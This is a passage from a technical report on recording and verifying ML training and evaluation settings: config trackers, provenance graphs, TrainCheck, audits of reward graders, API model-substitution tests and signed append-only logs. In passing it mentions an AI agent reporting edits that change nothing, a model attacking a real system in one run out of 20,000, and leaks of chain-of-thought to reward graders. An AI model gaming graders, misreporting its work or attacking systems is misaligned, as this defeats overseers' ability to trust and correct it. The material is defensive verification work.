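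The entries under `applied` are the hardest to obtain because they can't come from the configuration. The program has to log the coefficient it uses at each step. Verma's template has a single number for the coefficient, so a reader can't tell whether it came from the file, the merged settings or the training step. Even if the coefficient is logged, only a test of the running program would show that a gradient is cut off.

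### What the tools capture

Few teams write such files by hand. Most use *experiment trackers* such as MLflow and Weights and Biases, which provide a database and a web dashboard. The training program sends its settings and measurements to the tracker, which mostly stores what it receives. If the program sends the configuration file, the dashboard will show β as 0.04 in the example above. If it sends the merged settings, the dashboard will show 0. If a programmer typed 0.04 into the logging call, the dashboard will show 0.04 whatever the real coefficient is, and that entry will look as trustworthy as the other two.

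Hydra, an open-source configuration library, avoids some of this by saving the settings itself. It builds a program's configuration from several files and from values typed on the command line. By default, it creates a new output folder for every run, named after the date and time. According to Hydra's documentation, that folder contains the application's configuration in `config.yaml`, Hydra's own settings in `hydra.yaml`, and the changes typed on the command line in `overrides.yaml`. A reader can therefore see a setting's value and whether somebody typed it on the command line. Hydra also records its own version number and the final list of sources it used to build the configuration. According to the documentation, users should not override these fields.

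Hydra can save only the settings that pass through it. In the example, `config.yaml` would give β as 0.001, the typed value. If the launch program then read the environment variable itself, Hydra would not record the zero or the change at step 1,000. The saved file would accurately copy Hydra's result but be wrong for every step of the run.

Gin, a configuration library from Google, supplies arguments from a file when a program calls functions that the programmer has marked as configurable. It can report the full configuration or the *operative* configuration, which covers only the functions the program has called so far. If the file sets a coefficient for a penalty function that is never called, the operative configuration omits the coefficient. A user who posted code on GitHub for sending Gin's settings to a tracker recommended the operative configuration because the full one also includes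 unused parameters. A program that prints the operative configuration before training starts will leave out every function it hasn't yet called.

A value that the code passes directly also overrides Gin's. According to a copy of Gin's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, a function uses the value from the file "unless a value is explicitly provided by the caller". The source code of ALF, a reinforcement-learning library, includes a function that lists the configured values that were overridden in this way or otherwise not used. This is close to the detector of unused settings that Sculley and colleagues wanted in 2015. ALF's function would show that the 0.04 in the file was not used, but not which value replaced it.

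Another package, divik, saves Gin's operative configuration and calls it the "effective" configuration. That term is slightly too strong, because Gin records the value it passed to a function, but the function may ignore that value, divide it by 100 or apply it to the wrong layers.

The library that trains a model can also record how it was trained. *Integrated Reproducibility with Self-describing Machine Learning Models* (Wonsil, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes MERIT, a system built on Tribuo, a Java library from Oracle Labs. Every model that Tribuo trains stores the path and hash of the data file, each transformation of the data, the training settings, the library version, the operating system and the processor type. The user doesn't have to ask for this or send anything to a tracker. Because the record is part of the model, nobody can pair the model with another run's record by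 accident.

The main technical advantage of this arrangement is that the library can track the state of a random number generator as well as its seed. If a program trains three models in a row using one generator, the third model starts with the generator in the state that the first two left it in, so the seed alone is enough to repeat only the first. Tribuo therefore counts how often each training object has used its generator. To repeat the third model, MERIT recreates the generator from the seed, advances it twice and then trains. A tool that sits on top of a library can record the seed but normally has no access to the generator's state. It also needs an update whenever the library gains a new feature.

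Building MERIT exposed several bugs in Tribuo's own recording that had made some models impossible to reproduce. The bugs had gone unnoticed until someone tried to retrain a model from its record, which is a good argument for using records as well as keeping them. The records do not cover anything outside the Java library, or optimizations that the Java system makes while the program runs. MERIT works because Tribuo controls the whole training loop, which researchers who write their own loops would not accept. Wonsil and colleagues tested it on 32 combinations of task and algorithm, mostly decision trees, linear models and similar methods on small public datasets, which are much easier cases than a language model trained across hundreds of GPUs.

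The table places each tool on the scale from declared to effective configuration.

| Tool | What it captures about a setting | Nearest level | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, Weights and Biases | The value the program sends | Declared or resolved, depending on the program | Any later change the program doesn't send |
| Hydra | The composed value and what the user typed | Resolved | Values the program reads or changes elsewhere |
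| Gin, operative configuration | The value Gin supplied to a function that ran | Between resolved and effective | Values passed directly, and what the function did with its arguments |
| MERIT | The settings of the object that trained the model, and its random state | Between resolved and effective | Errors inside the training code, and anything below the Java library |

None of these tools captures the effective configuration, because each records only the values that went into the computation, not what the computation did with them. A team can combine the tools, for example by sending Gin's operative configuration to a tracker after the first hundred steps.

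### Provenance as a graph

A record of a single run leaves out where its inputs came from and where its outputs went. The history of a digital object is its *provenance*, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for describing it called PROV. Pina, Kunstmann and colleagues (2021) explain PROV's three basic concepts in *Provenance Supporting Hyperparameter Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset version, a configuration file or a set of weights. An *activity*, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, which may be a researcher, a company or software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

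Linking these gives a graph. For example, a training run used dataset version 3 and the configuration file to generate a set of weights, and an evaluation used those weights to generate a score. An investigator can follow the links backwards from the score to everything that went into it, or forwards from dataset version 3 to everything a fault in that dataset could have affected. Following them forwards is useful for the kind of error Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because a company that discovers a fault in one model's training can list the later models that learned from that model's transcripts.

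Pina and colleagues' two tools from 2021, Keras-Prov and DNNProv, are built on PROV. Keras-Prov works with the Keras library, while DNNProv is independent of the training library. Their data model separates *prospective* provenance, a description of the planned steps, from *retrospective* provenance, a description of the steps that took place, much like the distinction between declared and effective configurations. The model also covers changes made during training. If a function lowers the learning rate at the end of a training pass, the change can be recorded as an activity that took in one set of values and produced another. A reader could then see why the final rate differs from the one in the file.

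A shared standard is meant to let a team compare runs from different training libraries without writing a translator for each one. Pina and colleagues criticise several earlier machine-learning tools for inventing their own formats. However, a standard vocabulary does not make the entries accurate, since a PROV graph can be well formed even if it links a run to the wrong configuration file.

### Records of evaluations

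An evaluation record has to show how a model's text was scored. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log file for each evaluation. The log records the task, the model, the generation settings and whether the evaluation finished. It also contains the combined results and, for each test item, the model's messages, tool calls and score.

Keeping the transcript with the settings lets a reader check the settings against what happened in the run. For example, a task description of "no internet access" is wrong if a tool call returned a page from a public website. The absence of such a page does not confirm the description, because the model may have had internet access and never used it.

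In a second book, Verma proposes a more detailed record for any run in which a model generates text. Its fields fall into five groups: the identity of the model, tokenizer, template and test items; the software and hardware; how the engine ran the model, including number formats and caches; the scoring rules; and hashes of the raw outputs and scores. Verma recommends creating the record at launch, adding the output hashes at the end, and having a program reject any record that lacks a required field. The program should also reject names such as `main`, Git's usual name for the latest version, because the files they point to can change.

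In the book's sample record, the run name and study name both describe a test of tracking information over long texts, but the dataset entry is GSM8K, which consists of short mathematics problems. Verma marks the values as illustrative, so no results depend on them. Still, every required field is present and in the right format, so a program that checked only for completeness would accept the record.

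Verma distinguishes this record from a *replay bundle*. The record lets somebody audit a run and repeat it under the same conditions, while a replay bundle is for getting the same text again, character for character. That may also require the order and timing of all requests, the initial contents of the cache, the random states and an image of the whole software environment. Few readers need this, but someone investigating why a model attacked a real system in one run out of 20,000 might.

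Neither of Verma's templates has a field for network access, safeguards, or how the model snapshot relates to the released model. Anyone recording safety evaluations would have to add these fields, along with the scope of each.

Experimenters cannot always fill in every field of a run record. Kirichenko ran two of the study's four models through command-line programs that add hidden instructions to each request, and could not recover those instructions. The records show two versions of OpenAI's program during the study, and nobody recorded the version of Anthropic's. Kirichenko concludes that there is no way to tell whether the hidden instructions changed, and so rightly treats each model and its program as a single unit and does not attribute differences to the models alone.

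### Correcting a record

Editing a run record to correct a mistake destroys the evidence that the mistake existed, so anyone who used the old version has no way of finding out that it was wrong. In Kirichenko's study, each computation has a record with hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. When a record turns out to be wrong, it stays in place, marked "invalidated" with a reason, and the work continues under a new revision number. The new revision also cancels every record that depended on the old one, and the program has to compute those results again.

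This happened often. The study's main results come from the sixth revision, and a separate test of how small changes to a text affect its score is at revision five, after three invalidated records. That is a lot of corrections for a one-person project with fewer than 2,000 documents, and most studies probably make similar corrections without recording them. The figures are Kirichenko's own, and an author could still delete an embarrassing record before anyone saw it. Signed and dated records would make that harder.

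To avoid recomputing everything after each correction, the study stores intermediate results under the hash of the input text, together with the version of the language model that processed it. If a correction leaves a text unchanged, the program reuses the stored result. Any score whose inputs did not change must also match the earlier score to within a billionth. A larger difference would mean there had been an unrecorded change.

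If an error is only in the description of a run and not in the run itself, it can be corrected without new computation. Kirichenko found that a document describing the preparation of the texts gave the wrong number of broken words that the program had rejoined. The code and the prepared texts were correct, so a dated correction notice with the right figure, 6,955 cases in 124 documents, was enough.

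Verma's NF4 run was sound but mislabelled as NVFP4. Under Kirichenko's rules, the old record would remain with a reason such as "NVFP4 never ran on this hardware", and a new revision would give NF4. Nobody would have to repeat the training, but somebody would have to revisit every table and sentence that relied on the old entry. Verma's template has a field for such corrections, `source_status`, whose values include "canonical" and "retracted", but it doesn't link a record to the results that depend on it. That may be why the book's cost table still lists the NVFP4 run.

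### Cost, and what comparison can find

A program can fill in most of the fields in a run record at launch: the commit and any uncommitted changes, the hashes, the library versions, the hardware, the command, the seeds and the resolved configuration. Keeping complete records therefore takes less effort than it seems to. Even if nobody reads the records before then, they help a company that later has to supply a bill of materials, a list of the components that went into a product.

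Recording and checking a run usually takes little computing time too. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this time for AI agents that answer questions using tools. Writing the record of one execution took 0.19 milliseconds, checking it took 0.47 milliseconds and replaying it took 1.31 milliseconds. Running the agent again took 16.88 seconds, more than 8,000 times as long as the other three steps together. A training run has far more data to hash, but it also lasts far longer.

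The objection is stronger against very detailed recording. Wonsil and colleagues note that tools that record a script's individual operations can slow some programs dramatically. Verma distinguishes recording a setting from choosing one. Recording that a cache was on adds almost no overhead, whereas switching it off to make the output repeatable may slow the whole system.

A person has to fill in a few fields, because no program can work out what a run was for, why somebody invalidated it or what its settings were supposed to be. The intended settings matter most for safety, as in the case of Claude Opus 4, where there was no clear policy to record.

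People usually need to know only how two records differ, and software can find the differences without anyone reading either record in full. Wonsil and colleagues compared the records of two models, each built from many decision trees. Each record was about 2,000 lines long. Apart from timestamps, their tool reported three differences: the name of the training method, the fraction of features the program considered at each split, and whether it chose the split points at random. When they retrained a model on the same machine and compared the two records, only the timestamps differed.

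Verma organizes a guide to such comparisons by symptom. If a score has changed unexpectedly, the fields to compare first include the test items and their order, the token limit, the extraction rule and the prompt template. If the same prompt gives different text, they include the engine version, the number format, the cache and the other requests in the batch. Verma calls a difference in these fields the start of an investigation. If two runs differ in both library version and seed, comparing their records can't show which difference changed the score.

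Comparing resolved configurations is especially useful before anyone interprets an ablation. A run "with KL penalty" and a run "without" should differ in β and in nothing else that matters. If they also differ in the clipping rule, the ablation measures two changes at once. If a misspelled `kl_beta` left both runs at the default of zero, the comparison shows no difference, so the "with KL penalty" label must be wrong. A team can find this out in seconds, before starting the second run. The check misses the problem when the two values differ in the record but the program treats them alike, for example because a gradient is cut off.

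## Checking that recorded settings took effect

To find out whether a program uses its recorded values, researchers have to check the program itself. The easiest checks read only the configuration. Stronger checks inspect objects in memory, measure what a component does during the run, or change a setting to see whether the output changes.

### Rejecting a bad configuration before the run

The simplest check compares the configuration with the names and values that the program accepts. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (Dadras and Yurtsever, 2026) describes FedBrew, a research program that does this. FedBrew simulates federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the copies.

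FedBrew treats any setting name it doesn't recognise as an error. In Dadras and Yurtsever's example, `learning_rate` is misspelled as `laerning_rate`, so FedBrew reports an unknown configuration key and does not start training. The misspelled `kl_beta` would have failed this check too. Add-on algorithms can define their own settings, but FedBrew accepts those names only in runs that select the add-on, so an add-on setting left over from another experiment also causes an error if the add-on isn't selected.

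FedBrew also rejects invalid values, and it repeats its checks after merging in command-line settings, in case an invalid value has replaced a valid one from the file. A further stage, the preflight, looks for incompatible components and for data files that don't match their description. For example, it reports an error if the description specifies whole numbers but the file contains decimals. The `--validate-only` option runs all these checks without starting the training.

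Such checks do not detect a valid value that is not the intended one. Zero is a valid β, so the leftover environment variable in the earlier example would have passed. They also do not detect code that uses a value incorrectly. Suppose one client has 900 training examples, another has 100, and each processes 50 in a round. The standard method weights their models by the size of their training data, giving 0.9 and 0.1. A program that used the number of examples processed would weight the models equally, even with the same configuration file.

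Runs recorded with different seeds can also repeat each other's random choices. If a program adds the round number to the seed to choose clients, a run with seed 42 will use 44 in round 2, and a run with seed 43 will use 44 in round 1. The second run therefore repeats the first run's choices one round earlier. FedBrew avoids this by hashing the seed together with the round and other details.

When they change the code, Dadras and Yurtsever test for faults such as wrong averaging weights by comparing the program's result with one calculated independently. They also feed the program deliberate errors to make sure the checks respond, which is a sensible precaution because a check can itself be switched off or misconnected. They demonstrate individual cases, however, and do not measure how many real mistakes their checks would catch. *torchtest2* (2026) similarly tests checking tools for PyTorch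 by planting silent bugs in healthy models and recording which tools detect them.

### Reading values back at the start

Once the program has built its objects, it can read the settings back from them. For example, a PyTorch optimizer has a list called `param_groups`, which holds each group of weights with its learning rate and weight decay. The program can compare these values with the ones the experimenter intended. Rereading the configuration file would miss any mistake introduced between the file and the optimizer.

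A read-back should cover which weights a value applies to. Jiang and colleagues mention in their conference slides that weight decay was mistakenly applied to all the parameters of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, during training. Listing the weights that each decay value applies to can reveal this kind of error, which checking the value alone cannot.

The optimizer may even hold weights that the model no longer uses. Jiang and colleagues investigated a report from a user whose model had stopped learning after the user adapted the program to run on several GPUs. The user had created the optimizer first and then wrapped the model for parallel training, which replaced the model's weights with new ones. The optimizer still held the old weights, so its updates never reached the model, even if its learning rate was correct. The researchers confirmed the cause by comparing the model's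 weights with those in `param_groups`.

In the TensorFlow bug described earlier, reading the learning rate back from the user's variable would have confirmed the wrong value, so the check has to read it from the object that does the arithmetic. A read-back also shows the setting at only one moment, so it is worth repeating throughout the run.

### Counting what a component does

An object can hold the right value without using it. An *activity counter* records how often a component acted during the run and how large its effect was. For gradient clipping, it would count the steps on which clipping reduced the gradient's norm and log the size of each reduction.

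Most components need a count of how often they could have acted, as well as how often they did. For example, a count of zero blocked actions doesn't show whether a monitor was running. If the monitor examined 1,000 actions and blocked none, it was running, and perhaps none of them were harmful. If it examined none, it was off or disconnected.

The following pseudocode checks a KL penalty that should be part of the training objective. `intended` is a short list of values that a person wrote for this experiment, separately from the configuration file.

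```python
checked = active = 0

for step in range(total_steps):
    beta = trainer.beta                     # read back, every step
    if beta != intended.beta_at(step):
        stop("trainer is not using the intended beta")

    reward_loss, penalty = trainer.loss_parts(batches[step])

    if beta > 0 and step % 10 == 0:         # activity counter
        push = length(gradient(penalty, model.weights))
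        log(step, beta, penalty, push)
        checked += 1
        if push > tiny:
            active += 1
        if checked == 20 and active == 0:   # stop condition
            stop("KL penalty is not reaching the weights")

    trainer.update(reward_loss + penalty)

record.save(checked, active)
```

The counter measures the penalty's gradient as well as its size so that it can detect when the gradient is cut off. If it is, `push` is zero and the run stops after the twentieth check.

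The stop condition waits for 20 checks because even a working penalty has no effect at first. In the GRPO formula given earlier, the penalty's gradient with respect to each token's log-probability is β(1 − r). At the start, the model and the reference copy are identical, so r is 1 and the gradient is zero. Once r has fallen to 0.5, a β of 0.04 gives a gradient of 0.02. A rule that required a nonzero gradient on the first step would therefore stop every healthy run. If the gradient stays at zero, the program may be blocking it, or may be using the model in training as its own reference copy, which would keep r at 1.

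The extra gradient calculation runs every tenth step, so it should add less than a tenth to the training time. If training uses several GPUs, each needs its own counter, because of faults like the one in BLOOM's clipping.

Libraries usually add the penalty to the loss inside their own code. If a team calculates a separate copy of the penalty for the counter, the counter will show normal activity even if the library never adds the penalty.

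### Deriving the label from the record

After a run ends, a program can write the run's label from the measured values. For the example run `math-0417`, the label would be something like "KL 0.01 from step 1,000, none before" instead of "with KL penalty". People can still give a run a nickname, as long as the analysis groups runs by their recorded values.

If a script fills in the KL field because the run's name contains "KL", the name and the record will always agree, so comparing them can't expose a mistake. A label derived from the record repeats any error in the record, so its accuracy depends on how well the record was checked.

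### Learning the rules of correct training

Read-backs and counters require someone to decide in advance what to check. TrainCheck (Jiang et al., OSDI 2025) instead derives its checks from programs that already work.

TrainCheck runs a few trusted training programs, such as PyTorch's official examples, and logs their function calls and every change to the model and optimizer. It then searches the logs for five kinds of regularity, including two values staying equal and one event always happening during another. For example, the model's weights should change during a call to the optimizer's `step` function. The other three kinds concern the order of calls, their arguments and their outputs.

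Most regularities hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck has to infer. To catch the BLOOM fault, it needs a rule that copies of a weight on different GPUs stay equal. But most of a large model's weights are split between GPUs and should differ. In the researchers' logs, pairs that broke the rule outnumbered pairs that satisfied it by 38 to 1, so a method that kept only well-supported rules would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead looks for a property that separates the two sets of pairs. Here it finds a flag that marks whether a weight is split, and it applies the rule only to unsplit weights. If no property separates the sets, TrainCheck drops the rule.

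Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors to test the tool. TrainCheck caught 18, all within one training iteration of the fault first taking effect. It identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to it in the other 8. Detectors based on spikes, stalls and outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught only 2 errors. In the reproduction of the BLOOM fault, clipping first took effect in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. A difference of one hundred-millionth in a single value is enough to trigger that rule.

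One of the two misses involved a setting. A library miscalculated the total number of training steps, so training stopped early. TrainCheck missed the error because every step that ran was correct and because it does not track ordinary Python numbers, which would slow the program too much. Comparing the calculated number of steps with the intended number would have caught the error. The other miss was a fault in saving the model.

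A more basic limit for verifying settings is that TrainCheck looks for incorrect computation. Training without a KL penalty is correct computation, so a run whose β is zero by mistake satisfies every rule that TrainCheck could learn from good programs.

To measure false alarms, the researchers took 63 programs with no known bugs, learned rules from some, and tested those rules on others of the same type. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six programs and below 5% when they came from two or three. If these rates are shares of the rules tested, 100 rules could produce about two false alarms on a healthy run.

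The false-alarm rate can be much higher with less suitable examples. For the user whose optimizer held the old weights, TrainCheck used rules from a single, quite different program and reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Many of the 48 false alarms were easy to dismiss. For example, 26 were about a missing mathematical function that the user's model was never meant to contain.

TrainCheck usually added less than 2% to the training time when checking 100 rules, although one toy model took 1.6 times as long. Six example programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so the researchers had to choose which to keep, and TrainCheck can't catch a fault if the rule for it was left out or never learned. Of the errors it could detect, it caught 91% using rules learned from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings, and 76% using rules from five tutorials picked at random.

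*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) took a more manual approach, collecting common mistakes from research and developers' questions and writing checks for the properties those mistakes violate. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that looks for errors in training spread over many processors. The tool detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

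### Changing one thing and watching the output

If the library never adds the penalty to the loss, doubling β leaves the update unchanged. The one-batch intervention test described earlier therefore detects this fault, which the counter missed.

Redwood Research proposed a version of this check for graders after the accidents at Anthropic. The tester alters only the chain of thought in randomly chosen transcripts and has the reward code score them again. If the reward changes, the chain of thought is reaching the reward code. A program can run this test on thousands of transcripts without anyone reading the code of each training environment.

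An ordinary program that grades by running tests on the model's code should give the same transcript the same score every time, so one changed score is strong evidence of a leak. A language model used as the grader might pass an answer once and fail it the next, but Redwood expects that a test could still detect differences larger than this random variation.

To check whether altering the reasoning in a transcript affects the verdict, a tester can score each original transcript twice and its altered copy once. The two original scores show how often the verdict changes without any alteration. If that happens for 3% of transcripts, and altering the reasoning changes the verdict for 20%, a hundred transcripts would give about 3 changes against 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the verdict changed for only 4% of the altered copies, the tester would need roughly 5,000 transcripts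 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Counting changed verdicts is a better test than comparing average rewards, because altered reasoning may raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average unchanged. Pooling all the environments also weakens the test, because a leak in a few of them is harder to detect when most work properly.

A grader that reads the reasoning can still give the same score after a few words of it change. Replacing the reasoning with an open admission of cheating is more likely to change the score. If the score still doesn't change, the grader may be receiving the reasoning but not using it.

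A more direct test puts a random string in the chain of thought and searches for it in the text that the grader receives. The grader's randomness doesn't affect this test. But if another program summarises the reasoning before passing it on, the summary may omit the string but keep the meaning, and then only the intervention test could reveal the leak.

### How many samples an audit needs

Redwood also suggests that a person inspect the exact input to the reward code for 100 random samples. If a fault affects a fraction f of all episodes, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty episode is therefore

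1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The first and last rows of the table correspond to the two technical errors at Anthropic, which affected about 8% and less than 0.01% of the samples. The second row corresponds to the 1.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
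| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

If a rare fault affects a fraction f of episodes, an auditor needs about 3/f random samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 random samples contain no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. That is weak evidence for a claim about every episode, such as "no internet access", which needs an automated search of all of them.

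The formula holds only if the samples are independent and drawn at random from every kind of task, but samples from the same environment tend to be alike. Suppose the 8% fault affects every episode in 8% of a large number of equally sized environments, and the auditor takes ten episodes from each of ten environments. These 100 episodes amount to only ten independent samples, so the chance of finding the fault drops from over 99.9% to about 57%. When a fault is in an environment's code, inspecting one episode from every environment is better than sampling episodes at random or taking several from a few environments.

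It can also help to do extra auditing of influential parts of the training run, such as the end, as Redwood suggests. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes, but only ones in the last 1% of the run, it would affect 1% of the episodes there, and a sample of 100 of them would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty episode.

The other assumption is that the reviewer recognises the fault on seeing it. If a reviewer notices it only half the time, f in the formula has to be halved. A reviewer who doesn't know that graders should never see the reasoning won't report the fault, however many samples they read. Redwood's estimate therefore applies only if somebody has told the reviewer what to look for. Redwood suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

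The audit may also come too late for the first production model and protect only later ones, because there may be no representative set of episodes to sample until that model has trained. Redwood guesses that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments beforehand would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

### Edits that change nothing

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments, and an agent may report a change when the file is the same as before. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes one change at a time and a separate control program decides whether to run it, keep it or discard it. The control program rejects an edit that is empty or leaves the file identical byte for byte. When Wong deliberately submitted such an edit, the program skipped the training and recorded the attempt as a no-op.

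Checking that an edit changed the script doesn't show that it changed the run. In one set of experiments, the training script ran in a fast mode that took the batch size, the number of passes through the data and three other values from the environment instead of the script. The model kept proposing new batch sizes, and each edit passed the check because it changed the script, but none could affect the result. Reading the batch size back from the running program would have exposed the problem at the first attempt.

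The fault also distorted a comparison. Wong wanted to know whether a model repeats fewer failed ideas when it sees its earlier attempts, and expected it to do best when it also sees the reasons for them. In the first round, the model that saw the reasons got stuck on the batch size and repeated failed ideas in 80% of its attempts, the same rate as a model with no memory. Wong acknowledges that the comparison partly reflects the fast mode rather than the type of memory.

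Hashes of the script revealed a second fault. Each version of the experiment was supposed to start from the same script, but nobody reset it in the second of the three rounds, so the model that saw the reasons started with the improvements from another version. Only this round produced results in the order Wong had predicted, and Wong no longer counts it as support for the prediction. A hash of the starting files is easy to record, and comparing the hashes before the second version starts would prevent this mistake.

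### Testing which model an API serves

Testers often evaluate a model through an API, a service that accepts prompts over the internet and returns text. They specify the model by name but cannot directly observe which one produced the text. The provider may have compressed the model's weights to save money, or may be sending some requests to a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical question. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The similarity of two answers to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

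(average similarity within the trusted set) + (average within the API set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

If answers agree at 12 positions on average, both within each set and between the sets, the result is zero. If answers within each set still agree at 12 positions but answers from different sets agree at only 9, the result is 6. To find out how large a result chance alone can produce, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy. The test flags the API if its result is larger than almost all of these results.

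Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It almost always detected when one model was replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

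They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% significance level, the test would flag only one or two of 31 faithful services by chance. In some cases, the answers differed more from the original model's than an entirely different model's would have.

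A difference doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between instances of the same model even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model. In its trials, the test detected compression of a small model less than 20% of the time. Honest providers also choose their own sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and may add hidden instructions. According to *AgentProv* (2026), such instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution.

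*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, explicitly allows for these choices. The tester generates answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets the alarm threshold high enough that none of them triggers it. When the researchers calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test this way, it had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model.

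API-TAIL relies on the fact that a new temperature or a hidden instruction shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look unusual. For each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

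API-TAIL failed almost completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with default sampling. It never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The comparison with other tests also comes from the company that built API-TAIL.

Other researchers have looked for signals that depend less on the provider's settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a small temperature change only 8% of the time and gave a far higher reading when the underlying model changed. AgentProv compares which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, and it detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that AgentProv still compares the service with a single reference configuration, so an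 honest provider could also shift those choices by changing its instructions or sampling.

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Gao and colleagues' test needs only a trusted set of answers, which can come from the same API at an earlier date. An evaluator who saves a few hundred answers on the day of an evaluation can later test whether the service still behaves as it did then. The comparison reveals a change after the evaluation, but cannot show that the provider was serving the named model that day.

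## Making a record credible to outsiders

Most of these checks need access to the program that did the training or testing, but a customer or regulator usually receives only the finished record and has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a developer publishes a digitally signed record of the run `math-0417` and argues that it shows the KL penalty was in force from step 1,000. This argument depends on four premises, and the signature supports only some of them.

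| Premise | What can support it | What a signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| The named party made the record | A digital signature | Strong support, if nobody else has the key |
| Nobody has altered it | Hashes, and a log that outsiders keep track of | Exposes changes by others, but not by the signer |
| Its values came from the run itself | Re-running part of the run, trusted hardware or a mathematical proof | Nothing |
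| It is complete | A public log entry for every run, made before the run starts | Nothing |

An honest mistake can make a signed record false. If a program ignores the misspelled setting `kl_beta`, the team can still copy its value, 0.04, from the configuration file into the record and sign it, even though the run used a different value. The signature will still be valid, because it depends only on the record and the key.

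A record can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy safety test one time in ten. A developer who runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass. If a run passes, the developer can publish its signed record without disclosing the other 19 runs, which would change how readers judge the result.

Somebody could also attach a genuine record to the wrong run. Hu and colleagues tested this by moving claims between the records of AI agents whose answers cite sources. A checker that had the citation and a separate log of the run caught 18% of these swaps. Putting the same run number on both raised the figure to 23%, and hashing the claim, its source and the log together raised it to 99%. A single hash of the configuration, the log and the resulting weights can protect a training record in the same way. But the method assumes that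 the program writing the log records the run truthfully.

### Hashes, signatures and a log with three entries

To sign records, a developer creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A program combines the private key with the record's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. Changing one character of the record changes its hash, so the old signature fails the check.

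The developer can still change the record and sign it again. An *append-only log* addresses that problem because people can add entries but cannot change old ones without being noticed. In the simplest kind, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
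| 1 | `math-0415`, β = 0.04 | none | a41c |
| 2 | `math-0416`, β = 0 | a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | `math-0417`, β = 0.01 from step 1,000 | 7e90 | d258 |

A month later, somebody changes β in entry 2 from 0 to 0.04. The hash of entry 2 becomes 19bf, but entry 3 still contains 7e90, so the mismatch is obvious. To hide it, they have to put 19bf into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from d258 to 63ea. The three entries are now consistent again, and the developer can sign them all again. Only somebody who saved d258 before the change can tell that the log has been altered.

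Outsiders protect the log by keeping its latest hash, which covers every earlier entry. Large logs usually arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. A program hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To check that one entry belongs to a log of a million, a reader needs about 20 hashes instead of the whole log.

A log also helps to show when somebody made a claim. It preserves a false value as faithfully as a true one.

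### Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. Its model-signing tool hashes each file of a model and signs the list of hashes. The developer can log in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a fresh key to that account, so the developer doesn't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, its public append-only log. Somebody who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that the account is the one they expected. This shows who released the files and that they arrived intact. If one of the files lists the training settings, the signature covers that list too, but it doesn't show that the list is true.

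The in-toto framework provides a format for *attestations*, which are signed statements about how a file was made. An attestation identifies the file by its hash and gives the type of claim and the claim itself. One type, called a link, lists a step's input files, command and output files. A project's owner can also sign a layout that lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. A verifier then checks that the right people signed and that the output files of one step match the input files of the next.

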